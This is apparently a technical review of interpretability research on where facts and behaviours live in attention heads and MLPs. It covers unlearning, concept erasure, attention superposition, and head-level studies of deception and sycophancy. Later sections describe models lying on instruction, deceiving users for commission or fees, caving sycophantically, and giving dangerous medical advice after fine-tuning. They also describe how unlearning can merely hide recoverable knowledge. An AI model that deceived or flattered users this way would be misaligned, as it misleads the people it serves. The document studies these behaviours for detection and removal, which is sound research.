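The transplant test follows the method of *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025), which separates style from content. Nief and colleagues taught language models invented film casts, and trained a second version of each model on sentences of the same form that lacked those facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the attention weights at the last token could come from the second version with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the output matrix, which maps what the heads have collected back into the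 residual stream. Accuracy clearly fell when the MLP weights came from the model that had learned the facts but the output matrix did not. Nief and colleagues suggest that the output matrix learns to trigger the right lookup in the final MLPs. If so, attention does learn something specific to each new fact, but it may be closer to an index entry than to the fact itself.

The third test by Ko and colleagues concerned side effects. They asked two kinds of question about the same photograph: some that required stored knowledge ("Where does this person live?") and some that required only sight ("What color is this person's hair?"). For each weight, they calculated the average squared gradient, an estimate of how much the answers depend on that weight. This gives one list of importance values per kind of question, $F^{\text{identity}}$ and $F^{\text{vision}}$, and the overlap for a component $M$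 is the cosine between them:

$$\rho(M) = \cos\left(F^{\text{identity}}_M,\, F^{\text{vision}}_M\right)$$

The vision encoder and the projector had the highest overlap, followed by attention, and the language model's MLPs had the lowest. Changing the MLPs should therefore do the least harm to the model's ability to describe pictures. *AIM* (2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, found a similar separation in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where questions about identity clustered by person and questions about appearance clustered by type of question, regardless of who was pictured.

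### Removing the people again

Ko and colleagues then used these results for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses the knowledge in one set of examples (the forget set) but keeps the knowledge in another (the retain set). Their method, PAVA, ranks the MLP layers by their tracing effect for faces and trains only the top quarter. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open model that accepts images, these were layers 7 to 13 of 28. One part of the training objective makes the correct answers about the forgotten people less likely. The other part makes the model repeat its earlier answers about hair, clothing and background in the same photographs. PAVA therefore needs no data about anyone else, which helps when a company no longer has the original training data or shouldn't keep it.

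When the task was to forget 5% of the people, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers about those people fell from 84% to 36%. Its correct answers about the retained people fell from 83.4% to 74.9%, and its scores on fill-in-the-blank questions about them fell from 74.0% to 72.4%. Ko and colleagues also applied only the forgetting objective to different parts of the model to test whether the choice of layers mattered.

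| Part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained | Correct on forgotten people (%) | Correct on retained people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Top-ranked MLP layers | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Middle-ranked MLP layers | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Random MLP layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers with the largest tracing effect | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| Top-ranked MLP layers, with the visual objective (PAVA) | 36.0 | 74.9 |

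Training the attention layers barely worked, even though tracing had shown a strong effect there. This would be expected if those layers mainly retrieve knowledge stored elsewhere. But Ko and colleagues chose them by where attention acts at the last token, and attention in other layers may hold more of the stored information. The collapse with random MLP layers also shows that forgetting scores can mislead, because a ruined model appears to have forgotten everyone. All these figures come from single runs.

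An AI judge counted an answer as correct if it shared any specific fact with the truth, so guessing the right country was enough. Some of the remaining 36% may be lucky guesses, and Ko and colleagues give no score for a model that never saw the profiles. PAVA also did worse in harder settings. With 10% of the people to forget, correct answers about them fell only from 89% to 73%. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, with 5% to forget, they fell from 80% to 62%.

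It was better at resisting relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. When Ko and colleagues retrained the unlearned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the forgotten people, correct answers about the other forgotten people rose by 2.3 points on average, compared with 8.7 points when they had applied the forgetting objective to the whole language model.

Attention played a larger role in a text-only experiment. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, worked with a version of OLMo-7B that had memorised invented personal data and other documents. They trained it to forget part of this material by changing only layers 0 to 5, then scored the remaining knowledge from 0 to 1. The score was 0.614 after training attention alone, 0.292 after training MLPs alone and 0.147 after training both. MLPs again mattered more, but training them alone left about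 twice as much knowledge as training both. Training both also did more damage to the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge, which fell from 0.51 to 0.410, compared with 0.477 after training MLPs alone.

Even if MLPs hold most of the facts about a person, those facts may not be concentrated in a small group of neurons. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MANU, which prunes neurons based on their importance to the forget and retain sets, on three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Pruning changed almost nothing, so they concluded that knowledge of identity is distributed. Ko and colleagues found that MANU reduced correct answers about forgotten people from 84% to 46%, but correct answers about retained people fell just as far, to 45.7%.

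Sun and colleagues also found that a model can retain information about a person even when it answers fewer direct questions about them correctly. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the most selective method reduced correct answers to direct questions about the people it was meant to forget from 98.6% to 44.8%, while the figure for people it was meant to retain stayed at 93.7%. But the model's score on questions that required inferring information about the forgotten people from clues, such as their relationships, rose slightly from 71.1% to 75.6%. A model that had never been trained on the profiles scored 24.4%.

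All the people in these experiments were invented, and the models learned about them through fine-tuning on tidy profiles. A model learns about a famous person during pretraining, from thousands of news stories, biographies and captions that repeat the same facts in different forms. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their pattern sharper than it would be in deployed models. The broad division of labour probably carries over, since Meng and colleagues found it for facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. There is much less reason to expect the 79% and 58% figures to carry over.

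### Why image generators are different

Most methods for removing a celebrity from an image generator work on attention. Generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and these reach the image network through cross-attention layers, in which the picture supplies the queries and the prompt supplies the keys and values. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write this as

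$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i, \qquad \text{output} \propto \text{softmax}(q_i k_i^{T})\, v_i$$

where $c_i$ is the vector from the text encoder and $q_i$ represents the picture so far. If the prompt contains "Bruce Lee", the name can affect the picture only through the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. An engineer can solve directly for new matrices that treat "Bruce Lee" like some generic phrase and leave other names nearly unchanged, often without any further training. A language model has no such gateway. The name is already in the residual stream when processing starts, and MLPs can add facts to it from the first layer on.

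Cross-attention is a convenient place to intervene, but its popularity is poor evidence that faces are stored there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey erasure methods in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* and observe that most choose where to intervene without first testing which parts of the model are associated with the concept. Intervening elsewhere can also work. *TEA* (2026) removes celebrities by changing the text encoder, and at least 96.8% of the pictures of erased celebrities still contained a face. This needs checking because a picture with no face also counts as a successful erasure.

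Faces have a lot in common, so removing one can damage others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) compared methods for erasing Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured how much pictures of other celebrities changed, using FID, a distance between two sets of images that is lower when the sets are more alike. For pictures of Tom Cruise, the FID was 71.20 with MACE, which fine-tunes the model, and 13.11 with AdaVD, which leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts Bruce Lee's direction from the value vectors as the model generates the picture.

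Upman and colleagues argue that this direction also contains structure common to all faces. Their own method, CARE, records the value vectors of a few other concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$ and adjusts the target's vector $t$ before subtracting it:

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^{T} B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

$M$ is the number of other concepts, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method protects them. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that these concepts share, so $d$ mostly keeps what is distinctive about the target. With CARE, the shift for Tom Cruise fell to 5.89, and the erasure of Bruce Lee was slightly stronger than with AdaVD. But CARE doesn't always help. When it erased Melania Trump, pictures of Anne Hathaway shifted by 6.85, compared with 6.52 for AdaVD. When $\gamma$ was very small, CARE protected the shared structure so strongly that it failed to erase the target's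 face.

Blocking the link between the prompt and the image may also leave the model able to draw the face. Li and colleagues describe earlier attacks that searched for starting noise from which an "erased" model would draw the concept again. *VisualErase* (2026) argues on similar grounds that robust erasure has to remove both the visual process that produces the target and its link to the prompt. In its tests on celebrities, this approach kept the measured attack success rate at or below 8%.

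### What a 58% share means for removal

The transplant results of Ko and colleagues also show what a deletion would achieve, because putting only the new MLP weights into the original model produces essentially the same network as resetting all the attention weights in the fine-tuned model. Erasing everything that fine-tuning wrote into the heads would therefore leave about 79% of the gain in place, while resetting all the MLPs instead would leave 58%. These are shares of a log-probability gain, not of the number of facts, but they suggest that neither kind of component can be ignored.

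Switching heads off would look much more effective than resetting them. Heads carry the output of the MLPs to the last position, so without them the model may be unable to answer, as happened when Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject. Someone who tested the model only by asking it questions would conclude that it had forgotten the facts. But the MLPs would still write the facts at the position of the person's name, and researchers in earlier work cited by Chughtai and colleagues were able to read such facts out of the residual stream with a simple linear map. Anyone with access to the weights could do the same, or could retrain a few heads to retrieve the facts again. Blocking recall is therefore a poor way to meet a person's legal right to have their data deleted.

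Ko and colleagues always transplanted the attention weights of whole layers, so their 58% could come from ten of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model or from nearly all of them.

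## The case that a single head is the wrong unit

Counting those heads would be of little use if each head had several unrelated functions and each function were spread across several heads. Researchers call this arrangement attention superposition, after the older superposition hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference.

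### Three functions in two heads

Suppose a model needs one function that copies the name of a pathogen from earlier in a text, one that copies the name of a city and one that copies a surname, but has only two heads for all three. Each function has a strength $m$ in each head, which affects both where the head attends and what it writes. The strengths in heads 1 and 2 are (0.71, 0.71) for pathogens, (−0.97, 0.26) for cities and (0.26, −0.97) for surnames. When a text calls for function $f$, the two heads together write the output of function $g$ with strength

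$$c_{fg} = m_{1f}\,m_{1g} + m_{2f}\,m_{2g}$$

This equals 1 when $f$ and $g$ are the same function and −0.5 when they are different. If a later step discards negative values, each function works perfectly on its own. When a text needs two functions at once, each drops to half strength, so the arrangement only works well if the functions are rarely needed together.

| Function | Strength with both heads | Without head 1 | Without head 2 |
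|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen names | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| City names | 100% | 7% | 93% |
| Surnames | 100% | 93% | 7% |

Ablating either head leaves half of the pathogen function and nearly destroys one of the others. Without head 1, a pathogen name also wrongly triggers the city output at a strength of 0.18, because head 1 had been cancelling that output. Removing only the pathogen function would require deleting its output from both heads. The other two functions would then keep their full strength if the three outputs lie along separate directions.

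In a toy model from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers generated five artificial heads with random attention patterns and outputs, then trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. The five functions settled into a regular geometric arrangement across the two heads, much like those in earlier toy models of superposition. This tended to happen only when the matrices that determine what each head writes were mostly zeros. The toy model received its attention patterns ready-made and could combine them with negative strengths, whereas softmax makes every attention weight in a real head positive. It therefore shows that functions can share heads efficiently, but not that they do so in language models.

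A language model might need to share heads between patterns partly because a head's value and output matrices process only the word it attends to. "Keep in" suggests "mind" and "keep at" suggests "bay", but a head that attends to "keep" copies the same information in both cases. A LessWrong post, *an ov coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, explains that a model with more such patterns than heads can't give each pattern its own head. The patterns may still be separable. *Gated Attention Blocks* trained a modified attention layer to imitate one that had learned such patterns, and each pattern ended up in a single head.

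### Taking real attention layers apart

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) attempted a similar separation in real language models. For each attention layer, they trained a replacement made of thousands of small heads, each of which can write along only one direction. The replacement had to reproduce the original layer's output using only the most active small heads at each token. In Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 heads per layer, each replacement had about 6,000 small heads and used 64 at a time.

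Many of these small heads, which He et al. call attention units, have recognisable functions. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units represent the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. He et al. also found units that attend from every later word in a passage to keywords on one topic, such as medication instructions or alcohol addiction. They suggest that these units keep the model's vocabulary on topic, but didn't test this.

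To measure spread in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues calculated how much of each unit's output came from each original head, then counted the fewest heads that together supplied more than 90% of it. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two and the rest needed three or more. In the main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that needed at least three. "Several heads" would ordinarily include two, which brings the figure closer to half.

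The 90% threshold also makes units look more spread out than they may be. A unit that gets 89% of its output from one head and 11% from another counts as needing two heads, although its effective number of heads is 1.24. In the decomposition, groups of small heads share the weights that determine where they attend, so they aren't fully independent. In one set of tests, the replacement left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and He and colleagues don't report the same count for Llama-3.1-8B.

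In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether the head is the right unit. They trained a network with 100,000 features per layer to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a second version in which each feature had to use a single head. To reach the same error, the second version usually needed two to four times as many active features.

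The comparison is somewhat biased towards superposition, because a feature that can mix heads has more freedom to fit the data, so the quality of the features is more persuasive evidence than the error. Features in the single-head version linked seemingly unrelated words much more often. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. An autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They describe all these results as preliminary and the single-head result as a moderate update towards attention superposition.

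Earlier evidence came from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each direction $d_i$ that the autoencoder learned therefore has one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice estimates how much head $k$ contributes:

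$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

This design allows a feature to draw on several heads at once, and He and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some features do. Kissane and colleagues put more emphasis on heads with several functions. They read the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related, and concluded that about 90% of the heads have at least two different functions. This conclusion depends on human judgement about which features are related, so they checked one head without the autoencoder. Ablating it did more damage to two tasks with little in common, copying digits and completing web addresses, than ablating any other head in its layer.

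### Directions inside a head

If one head does several jobs, a direction inside it might be a better unit. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for such directions in the matrices that determine where a head attends. Multiplying a head's query and key matrices together gives a single matrix $\Omega$. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a weight $\sigma_k$. The head's score for attending from a position with vector $r$ to one with vector $s$ is then a sum:

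$$r^{T}\Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s)$$

A term is large only if $r$ contains the direction $u_k$ and $s$ contains its partner $v_k$. If each pair corresponds to a pair of concepts, the decomposition shows which concepts made the head attend.

Franco and colleagues first tested this in a toy model where they knew the true concepts. They trained a head to attend whenever any of 20 chosen pairs of concepts appeared, and its singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a head trained to detect a single pair must develop singular vectors that match it. But when a head has to track more concepts than it has dimensions, some concepts share directions, so superposition can occur within a head too.

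Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match concepts, a few terms should account for most of a head's attention. They studied heads in Pythia-160M already known to help work out which of two people receives an object. One to four of the 64 terms were typically enough to reach the observed preference for a word. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it wasn't due only to a few large weights.

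The evidence is indirect, and the heads came from a well-understood circuit, so they may have a cleaner structure than most. Franco and colleagues studied where heads attend but not what they write, and they didn't compare singular vectors with whole heads as units. Their results make directions inside heads plausible candidates for removal, but don't show that removing directions works better than removing whole heads.

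### Functions that do sit in one head

Some functions are concentrated enough that the head is a reasonable unit. The best-known example is induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues measured each head's contribution to induction and found that one head in layer 5 scored 4.00, while the next highest scored 0.89. Jermyn and colleagues also found that features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

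Heads that look redundant can also have different functions. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that one of them specialises in longer repeated sequences. When they changed an earlier word so that only the last word before the prediction still matched, that head's average attention to the expected word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

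But even a concentrated function can contain parts that several heads share. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from the dominant induction head and another head in the same layer. Ablating the dominant head would therefore stop most induction but leave about half of this unit's output. How well heads work as units depends on the function, and there is not yet a good way to predict which functions are concentrated in a single head.

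### The late-2026 argument about neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the belief that individual neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Apparent mixtures often turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing.

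Other work supports parts of this argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

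These findings all concern neurons in MLPs, not attention heads. They weaken one argument for attention superposition, because He and colleagues reasoned partly by analogy with neurons that seemed to mix concepts. They don't affect the direct measurements of how units spread across heads. A head can also serve several functions more easily than a neuron can. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, while a head in Llama-3.1-8B can write along 128 independent directions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers MLPs fairly tractable already but expects attention to require parameter decomposition, which breaks a model's weights into simpler parts.

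A meaningful unit can still be a poor target for removal. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove knowledge about hacking would also affect a fact about the Bible. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

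Larger models also use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep error from rising by more than 2.9%, the same limit for every model. In the Gemma 3 family, that number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although it fell as a share of the model's neurons from 37.9% to 21.5%.

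### What this view predicts for removal

If heads share functions, cutting whole heads should damage unrelated abilities, while cutting only the relevant directions inside them should do less damage. Su and colleagues saw side effects with their "San Francisco" heads, and Brinton and colleagues saw them with translation heads, which fits the first prediction. But neither experiment shows that cutting directions would have done less damage.

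In the worked example, deleting the pathogen direction from head 1 alone would leave half of the function in head 2. For the quarter of units in Pythia-160M that need three or more heads, an engineer would have to find and delete the matching direction in every head involved. The search would be harder still if units were also shared between layers.

He et al., Jermyn et al., Kissane et al. and Franco et al. studied functions such as arithmetic, induction and tracking names, and none reports a comparison between cutting heads and cutting directions for a harmful concept. Orgad et al. suppressed harmful answers by zeroing individual weights scattered over many components, which is a much finer cut than removing a head, but they did not test directions inside heads. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) is the closest in subject matter. They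 used neurons to examine models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

A fair test would adjust both kinds of cut until they reduced the harmful ability by the same amount, then compare the damage to other abilities. Otherwise the cut along directions could look safer just because it removed less.

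## How many heads deception, sycophancy and harmful advice depend on

Despite these doubts about treating the head as a unit, most experiments on deception have cut or patched whole heads. In the earliest ones, researchers told a model to lie, which makes lies easy to produce and check.

### Lying on instruction

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a large chat model from Meta, whether simple statements were true. They kept only statements that a much smaller model classified correctly, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge. On the scientific statements, the model answered 96.2% correctly with an ordinary system prompt and 4.4% correctly with a prompt that told it to be deceitful. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lying model must have computed the correct answer and then reversed it. Probes gave further evidence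 of this reversal. Many of those trained to recognise true statements in honest runs also worked in lying runs up to the middle layers, but after about layer 23 they tended to give the opposite answer.

Campbell and colleagues then patched activity from honest runs into lying runs. Patching every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They next left one head at a time out of the patch on a sample of 50 statements and kept the 46 heads whose absence lowered accuracy, or 0.9% of the model's 5,120 heads. Patching only these 46 raised accuracy on the scientific statements to 83%, compared with 64% for all 320 heads in the five layers, perhaps because some of the other heads make honest answers less likely.

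The evidence that patching these heads changes the model's answers is stronger than the evidence that 46 is the right number of heads. With a sample of 50 statements, leaving out a head has a measurable effect only if it changes at least one answer, so smaller effects are recorded as zero. The search for individual heads also covered only 5 of the model's 80 layers. Patching the same 46 heads worked unevenly on other topics. Accuracy after patching was 72.1% for statements about companies but only 40.2% for inventions, where the honest model scored 81.1%.

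Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, removed heads instead of patching them. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in answer to questions such as what the capital of Australia is. They chose questions that the model almost always got right when it answered normally and almost always got wrong when it was lying. They first found the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the head whose removal reduced it the most in combination with the first, and continued until they had 12 of the model's 1,024 heads. This search takes about 12,000 tests. Setting the 12 heads to zero reduced wrong answers to the level of the model's ordinary mistakes.

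In a longer example, the model had to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, and it described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it described the founder of Amazon. MLPs were also involved. When Huan and colleagues zeroed them in layers 1 to 15 at the formatting tokens between the question and the answer, the model told the truth.

Instructed lying is a poor proxy for lying that a model does without being told to. The model doesn't mislead the person who asked for the lie, and it doesn't have to work out that a lie would be useful, so the heads may carry only the instruction. Huan and colleagues found some evidence of this. Around layers 11 and 12, the formatting tokens attend to words such as "lie", and blocking that attention disrupted the lying. A head that passes on the instruction to give a wrong answer would look like a lying head in this experiment, but it might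 do nothing when a model misleads a customer without being told to. Huan and colleagues did study a sales agent whose prompt gave it a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, but in that test they steered whole layers instead of removing heads.

### Deception that pays

Merrill and Srivastava built five settings in which deception pays but the prompt never asks for it:

- In a card game, a player puts cards face down and can misstate their rank.
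- A guide who earns a fee for each instruction directs someone through a maze.
- A financial adviser earns the highest commission on the worst product.
- A used-car seller knows about defects that the buyer is asking about.
- A job candidate can invent a better offer from another employer.

The rules and the state of each game determine whether a move was deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's honesty from its text.

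Some of the prompts come close to instructing the model to deceive, however. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and the job candidate's list of permitted actions includes claiming a higher offer. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it was a mistake. The design still has a big advantage over telling the model to lie. For each starting situation, Merrill and Srivastava kept one honest and one deceptive response to the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't explain the difference between the two.

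The four models they tested write out their reasoning before they act. To find where a model commits to deceiving, Merrill and Srivastava kept its reasoning up to sentence $k$, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured the share of endings that were deceptive, $p_k$. The effect of a sentence is the change it makes to that share:

$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

A sentence counts as a commitment to deceive if $\Delta_k$ is above 0.3, for example if it raises the share of deceptive endings from 40% to 75%. With 50 samples, a change of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so sampling noise alone would rarely produce it. Testing every sentence would have taken a lot of compute, so a binary search first found roughly where deceptive endings became the majority, and more sentences were then tested around the largest jump.

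In one investment example, the jump comes when the model concludes that the adviser should recommend the option with the higher commission. In a test with 100 examples, most human readers predicted deception for 26.1% of excerpts that stopped just before the sentence where the jump occurs and for 78.7% of excerpts that included it.

Many deceptive responses contain no such sentence. The share that contain one ranges from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. In the others, deception presumably builds up gradually or is likely from the start. The results on heads apply only to responses where deception arises abruptly, at such a sentence.

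For each commitment sentence, Merrill and Srivastava took an honest continuation of the same reasoning and patched its activity into the deceptive continuation. For each model, they used the smallest set of heads they tried that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token. They chose the heads using only the card game and kept them for the other settings.

The table shows how much the probability fell with three kinds of patch. In each pair, the first figure is for new examples of the card game and the second is the average for the other settings.

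| Model | Head set | Honest activity (%) | Honest activity in random heads (%) | Unrelated deceptive activity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 / 52.8 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 32.5 / 18.7 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 / 48.2 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 34.3 / 20.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 / 30.7 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 34.2 / 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 / 77.3 | 27.9 / 28.8 | 67.1 / 69.1 |

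The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, and they also matter in settings that weren't used to select them. This is good evidence that deception about a card and deception about a car depend on some of the same heads.

The last column shows a stricter control, in which the selected heads received activity from deceptive sentences in unrelated responses. If the heads affected the sentence only by carrying honesty or deception, this patch should have done little, but in GPT-OSS-20B it produced most of the effect. Some of this is unavoidable, because activity from a different text makes any particular sentence less likely. The difference between the two patches is a better estimate of what honesty contributes. In the card game, the sentence's probability was lower after the honest patch than after the unrelated deceptive patch, by about 37% in Qwen-7B, 29% in Qwen-14B, 25% in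 GPT-OSS-20B and 17% in Llama-8B. The heads seem to carry something specific to deception, but it has a much smaller effect than the headline figures.

Merrill and Srivastava also found that changes in attention accompany commitment. They trained classifiers to recognise commitment sentences in four settings and tested them in the fifth. Classifiers based on where the model was attending reached an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73, while classifiers based on the words were close to chance. The most useful signals were shifts in how strongly the model attended to the current sentence compared with earlier text. These results support a role for attention in all five settings, although an AUROC of 0.73 is far too low to detect commitment reliably.

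### Why a less likely sentence is not removal

The patching results concern one exact sentence. Because the score is an average per token, halving it makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely as a whole. But the model could still tell the same lie in different words, which the patching experiments don't measure.

Patching also needs an honest continuation of the same reasoning to copy from, which a developer wouldn't normally have when a deployed model starts to deceive. It doesn't change the heads' weights, so the model can deceive again as soon as the patching stops. Merrill and Srivastava report no test of whether the patched heads also serve unrelated tasks, so deleting the 128 heads in GPT-OSS-20B could badly damage the model's other abilities.

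A steering experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. Merrill and Srivastava averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activity at the 32 heads in Qwen-7B. From each setting, they took ten pieces of unfinished reasoning that usually led to deception. They added the difference to the heads while the model wrote the next 50 tokens, then let it finish without steering. Deceptive endings fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%.

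They regard this as a lower bound, because the steering was brief and the model could commit to deception again afterwards. Longer or stronger steering may well work better. But the result shows that a large change in the likelihood of one sentence guarantees little about what a model eventually does.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is easier to test than deception. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions, expressed polite doubt about the answers, and measured how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. They trained a probe on each head to recognise this change, then steered the heads with the most accurate probes away from it.

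Reversals fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Steering the MLPs or the residual stream was less effective. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, so they are plausible places to intervene.

The first of these results, Gemma's drop, could easily be due to chance. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma reversed 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 afterwards. Llama's drop, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much more convincing, although steering its heads in a random direction also reduced the rate, to 42.7%.

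Choosing heads by probe accuracy can also pick the wrong ones. *COMPASS* (2026) steered the heads whose probes best distinguished correct maths answers from incorrect ones, and found little or no improvement. Sometimes the steering made the model worse.

Other evidence suggests that sycophancy isn't concentrated in a few heads. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used personas to produce three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving in to avoid conflict. They ablated 96 heads in six layers and found 26 that mattered more for the warm kind than for the others. No head was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Even ablating all the most important heads for the warm kind together disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect.

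Flattery was nevertheless easy to induce. Adding eight directions to the residual stream of a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change that the flattering persona caused, but removing the same directions from a flattering run had almost no effect. A few directions can therefore switch a behaviour on even when the model has many other ways of producing it. Jain and colleagues studied one model, and their personas raise the same kind of problem as instructed lying, because the heads may partly reflect the persona's description.

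### Copying heads into a model that gives bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An exploratory forum post from August 2026 describes an attempt to undo the bad advice by copying heads. Its author took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to give dangerous medical answers, ran both it and the original model on the same questions, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activity at selected components with the original's.

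The candidates were 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP layers. The search tested 200 of these one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions, then built up a set from the best ones. It rejected any component that lowered the model's score on an elementary science test by too much. It stopped at 17 heads, 2.2% of all heads, all between layers 12 and 19. Another language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which version of the model had produced them.

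| Version of the model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The author thinks copying heads works better than removing a direction because the behaviour is spread across many weak contributors. That may be true, but copying might work better simply because it brings in much more of the original model's work. The 17 heads supply 2,176 numbers at each token, which a safe model has just computed for the question at hand, while a single direction is the same for every question.

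The result is also weak evidence of where the bad advice is stored. According to the post, the fine-tuning changed only MLP weights. If so, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and their activity differs only because they receive different inputs. This fits the view that heads move information that MLPs store. It also means that restoring the heads' original weights couldn't repair the model. The repair as tested requires running the safe model alongside the unsafe one.

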